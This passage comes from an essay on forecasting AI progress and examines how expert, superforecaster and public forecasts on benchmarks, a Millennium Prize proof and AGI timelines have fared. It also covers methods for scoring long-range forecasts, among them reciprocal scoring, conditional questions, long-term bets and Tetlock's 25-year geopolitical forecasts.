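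The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. Each problem was worth nearly 7 percentage points, and the model that scored 33% solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, though together they had solved three different problems. Even so, AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 within weeks.

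Superforecasters made similar mistakes. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The panel was right, however, not to expect large effects on economic growth and employment by now.

This list makes the panel look more pessimistic about AI than it may turn out to be. We can see by 2026 that AI has beaten a forecast for 2030, but we can't be sure it has fallen short of one until 2030, so almost all the forecasts settled early are underestimates. The 2022 tournament's benchmark questions and AI Digest's survey are fairer tests because their deadlines have passed. The tournament also produced clear underestimates, but AI Digest's respondents were about right on several benchmarks.

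### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a proof for a Millennium Prize problem, as Chivers reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute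 expertise on the subject. By December, AI had helped to solve several of the prize problems.

If the institute counts the September proof, the experts' three forecasts will have Brier scores of 1.62, 1.28 and 0.32. Even an expert more optimistic than 90% of the others gave only a 44.5% chance by 2027, which would score worse than a forecast of 50%. This underestimate would fit the pattern of the other AI results.

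Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the prize's rules rather than expectations about AI's mathematical ability. Several respondents pointed out that at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award, so they considered 2027 and 2030 almost impossible however good AI became. Others disagreed about how much help from AI would count as substantial. The panel's written rules reduce such confusion but don't remove it. Murphy and colleagues had to drop another question, about AI in schools, because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways.

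The experts also had to decide which unscored predictions to believe. Many of those with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that its researchers and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore this or dismiss it as company talk. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. The chief executive's prediction was much more accurate, although a rival produced the proof, about two months late.

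Past accuracy was not a useful guide either. The institute had scores from earlier studies for some members of the public, and those with worse scores tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium question. The correlation was weak, and the same people also expected more sales of AI-discovered drugs and more trips in driverless cars. They may expect rapid change in general, as the experts in the 2022 tournament seemed to.

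### Writing a rule for AGI

Forecasts about benchmarks are easy to score, but most people who ask about AI timelines want to know about AGI. Forecasting organisers have tried several ways of deciding when it has arrived.

Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass several tests. It must hold a convincing typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of a US college admissions test and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. These tests give people something definite to forecast, but they can conflict with common sense, since an AI that could do most office work but couldn't learn the game would not count. During 2022, the forecasters' median date moved more than a decade earlier.

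The 2022 tournament used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's opinion to settle a question about AGI, asking whether he would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts are the better forecasters will rise by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, those odds will fall by less than a tenth.

The expert panel decides whether AGI exists by a vote of its own members. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panelists for the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

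The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives at all, a condition people can easily leave out when they repeat the date. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. These figures combine the medians of separate answers, so they only roughly describe any one expert.

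Similar confusion affects the panel's question about how fast AI will progress by 2030. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description. Murphy and colleagues report the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would.

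### How the panel changed its mind

The institute has published few repeated forecasts so far. Its June 2026 report describes repeating only one question, about AI's overall impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over about nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

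In 2022, superforecasters expected much slower AI progress than experts did. The two groups' forecasts are now close, and on some questions superforecasters expect faster progress. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts say 2030 and the public says 2037. They forecast AGI in 2047, three years earlier than the experts do under the same condition.

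One possible explanation is that superforecasters learned from their mistakes after the institute published the tournament's results in 2025. But everyone could see that AI was improving quickly, whether or not their forecasts had been scored. The superforecasters on the panel may also be different people from those in the tournament.

### Scored against unscored

The closest thing to a comparison on the same subject is in mathematics. In an unscored survey in December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems. The expert panel's forecasts, which were eligible for prizes, imply a 50% chance by about 2037. Both dates were far too late, but the scored forecast was about 17 years closer.

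Scoring is only one possible reason. The panel answered at least eight months later, soon after AI reached gold-level performance at the mathematical olympiad. Its question also set a lower bar, requiring only that AI give substantial help. The panel included economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and their opinions on this question were similar.

Todd has made both informal and formal forecasts. In March 2025 he published some rough figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, without treating them as formal forecasts. He now counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. Of his later, formal forecasts on the panel, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow. The sample is tiny and he graded it himself, but when he was wrong he underestimated the pace of progress, whether or not he expected to be scored.

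He attributes his errors to two mistakes, which also have little to do with effort or honesty. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise in the middle of their range. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate. Checking old forecasts against events may have helped him correct them, but he could have checked his informal forecasts the same way.

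None of the three projects randomly assigned people to scored and unscored forecasts of AI, so they can't show how much scoring helps. Murphy and colleagues justify their prizes by citing an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021), in which people rewarded under proper scoring rules made more accurate forecasts than people without such rewards. The institute could test this for AI by offering prizes and scores to a random half of the 1,400 members of the public on its panel, paying the other half a flat fee, and asking both halves benchmark questions that resolve within a year. If the scored half was more accurate only after the first results came in, that would suggest that feedback helped rather than the prizes.

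## Can a forecast about a distant event be scored before its date?

Someone who predicts in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2040 may have to wait until 2040 for a score. That is too late to improve their other forecasts or to help anyone decide whether to believe this one, and a prize paid that late is a weak incentive. Short-run scores are a poor substitute, since accuracy on the 2022 tournament's early questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Researchers have therefore looked for something else to score in the meantime.

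### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict one another's answers. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks both the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Forecasters earn more the closer their answers are to the other group's median, so they can be paid before the outcome is known.

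If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, they should also work hard and report their best guess. But if they expect the others to copy the first number they find in a search, they can win by copying it too. In a simplified example, Karger and colleagues show that one person known to always do the work is enough to make the rest do it.

The researchers tested the method on questions that resolved within four weeks, so that they could check the answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.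 The third group knew that nobody would score its forecasts and that the winners would be drawn at random.

The median forecaster's error was 0.19 standard deviations lower with prizes for accuracy than with random prizes, and 0.18 lower with prizes for matching the panel. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of possible outcomes, prizes for accuracy worked slightly better. That measure is less trustworthy because it adds up the errors at five points in the range, which rewards ranges that are too narrow.

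The experiment is also one of the cleanest comparisons of scored and unscored forecasts, because the prizes were the same size and only the way to win them was different. Scoring helped, but choosing better forecasters seems to have helped more. The 17 superforecasters who took the survey also competed for accuracy prizes, and they beat the unscored group by 0.53 standard deviations. They spent over two hours on the survey, while everyone else spent about 40 minutes.

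Matching the panel worked because superforecasters are good at predicting next month's oil price. For 2040 the panel could be badly wrong, and the method would reward people for the same mistake. Karger and colleagues saw something like this in August 2020, when they asked two teams of proven forecasters to predict COVID-19 deaths in the United States and the effects of 13 policies. The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives (a rank correlation of 0.83). But the median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy estimates this way, and the teams' agreement doesn't show that they were right.

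The danger is greater for forecasts about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the experts underestimated AI's progress on tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it even more. If an organiser had paid the experts to match the superforecasters, the experts would have had a reason to lower their own forecasts, which were more accurate.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they know that the other group doesn't. Karger and colleagues reply that if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But the prize depends on the team's median, so whoever finds the evidence also has to persuade about half the team. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

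### Questions that resolve sooner

A forecast for 2040 also has implications for earlier years. Suppose Hana thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. She also thinks that, if it is coming by then, there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to run a small company unaided by 2028, and a 30% chance otherwise. Her forecast for 2028 should therefore be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

If AI can do the task by 2028, the forecaster should raise her forecast of AGI by 2040 to 54/66, or 82%. If not, she should lower it to 6/34, or 18%.

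Hana's 66% gets a score in 2028, but nobody can yet score the 90% and 30% that connect it to AGI. Someone who thinks AI is just as likely to be able to run a small company whether or not AGI is near would learn nothing about 2040 from the result.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions with early answers that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and related risks, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it happened or didn't. A question scored well if they expected its answer to change their view substantially, so an event that would change their view a lot but was very unlikely scored badly.

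The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but still not very informative. The best of them, on whether AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. McCaslin and colleagues don't know yet whether people will change their minds in the way they said they would, and suggest checking when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

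People also disagree about which early events matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI cared most about questions on alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sceptics cared most about questions on lethal technologies and demonstrations of actual harm. The answer to a question could therefore change one side's view but not the other's.

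### A bet on AI progress

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet against rapid progress. They listed seven milestones:

- more than 80% on every subject in the MMLU test
- more than 90% on the MATH test without a calculator
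- more than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run on a vast scale, for example one using $1 billion of hardware
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed
- Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. One person bet $500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Another bet $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

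The odds show only roughly what each side believed. In the 2030 bet, Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500, so the bet was worth taking if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose. Their opponent needed more than a 75% chance, so people who agreed with the original post's 30% could sensibly refuse, as several readers pointed out.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the first deadline. They were right to concede, because AI had passed the MATH and olympiad milestones by July 2025. Barnett had not looked closely at the MATH problems until a model did unexpectedly well on them. He then estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. He still thought they had probably been right about the dishes.

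Barnett lost the bet, but this did not settle the argument about timelines. He moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader argued that he should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, as the original post had suggested. Barnett replied that doing well on tests is very different from transforming the world. The bet had the same weakness as other early questions, because the two sides disagreed about what the milestones implied.

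### Why few people make long bets

Only two people took up the offer, although many of the forum's readers expected advanced AI soon. The others may have doubted their own forecasts, but a long bet can also be a bad investment for someone who is right. Winning the 2030 bet would have earned $500 on a stake of $1,500, or less than 4% a year if the bettor had to set the money aside.

The Long Now Foundation registers long bets and invests the stakes. According to *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, both sides put up the same amount, and the winner's chosen charity gets the stakes plus half of the investment income. Suppose each side stakes $1,000 for ten years and the investments grow by 7% a year. The winner's charity receives about $2,967, but either side could have invested their $1,000 separately and given a charity $1,967 without risking a loss on the bet. The bet is therefore worthwhile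 only for someone at least 66% sure of winning. If one person thinks an event has a 60% chance and another thinks 40%, neither is confident enough to bet.

Prediction markets have a similar problem, which exchanges now try to reduce by paying interest on traders' positions. Maresca (2026) simulated this with language models as traders in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* In the simulation, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost when a deadline was moved from four days away to two years away.

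Interest doesn't help people who expect AI to kill everyone or make money useless, because they couldn't spend their winnings if they were right. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, got around this by having Caplan pay first. If the world hasn't ended by January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him back more. The bet is in effect a loan, so agreeing to it reveals a belief in doom only if the interest rate is higher than the borrower would pay elsewhere.

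Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. The blogger jefftk (2019) discusses bets running as far as 2050 in *Long Term Bets* and asks whether both sides will still be around. He mostly bets with people he trusts and confirms the terms by email.

Besiroglu, writing as Tamay (2022) in *Tamay's Shortform*, proposed a way to settle long-term bets early. After about five years, both sides would secretly report their current odds to an intermediary. Either could then end the bet, with a payment based on how far the average of their reported odds had moved from the original odds. To discourage lying, both would have to accept further bets at the odds they reported.

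A reader objected that money could change hands even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose one person thinks an event is 80% likely, the other thinks 20%, and they bet at 40%. If they still believe the same things five years later, the bet settles at their average of 50%, and the first person gets paid only for negotiating good odds.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

A few long-range forecasts are now old enough to grade. Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

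In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared the answers with a forecast that gives every case the base rate, meaning the overall rate of change. Nobody could have known this rate in advance, so it was a demanding standard. The Brier scores in the table are converted.

| Subject and years ahead | Share that changed | Always stating the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
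|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear status, 10 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 | 12% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation easily beat the base rate over 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes also beat the base rate, but did no better than other forecasters.

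All of the forecasts got worse with distance, partly because more had changed after 25 years, which made the questions harder. Comparing the scores with the base rate allows for this. The border forecasts had about a third less error than the base rate at five years, but only about an eighth less at 25. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that these forecasts would be no better than always saying 50% after just over 50 years, but this is a long extrapolation from three points.

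The forecasters did this well with little time and little at stake. They answered anonymously and usually spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, roughly a minute per forecast. But unlike most people who make casual predictions, they had to give probabilities on questions with stated criteria. The nuclear specialists' success also depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

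### Slow changes and fast ones

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Even after 25 years, 77% of the border questions and 88% of the nuclear ones had ended in no change. Expecting no change is a good starting point for such questions, but superforecasters made the mistake of expecting it for AI in 2022.

Nuclear specialists also knew from past cases what to look for. A country usually builds a bomb only if it has a weapons programme and faces a serious threat to its security, and if other governments fail to dissuade it. AGI forecasters have no past cases to learn from.

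The yearly risk of a border change may also be fairly steady. At a constant risk, an event with a 10% chance of happening within five years has a 19% chance within ten years and a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance within 25. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. The formula is a useful check on forecasts of slow change, but it could mislead people about AI, because the yearly chance of AGI might rise if AI speeds up its own development or fall if progress runs into an obstacle.

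Tetlock and colleagues warn that even a good long-range record can depend on nothing dramatic happening. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the others. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists' average score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 1.70, worse than the others' 1.46 (both converted).
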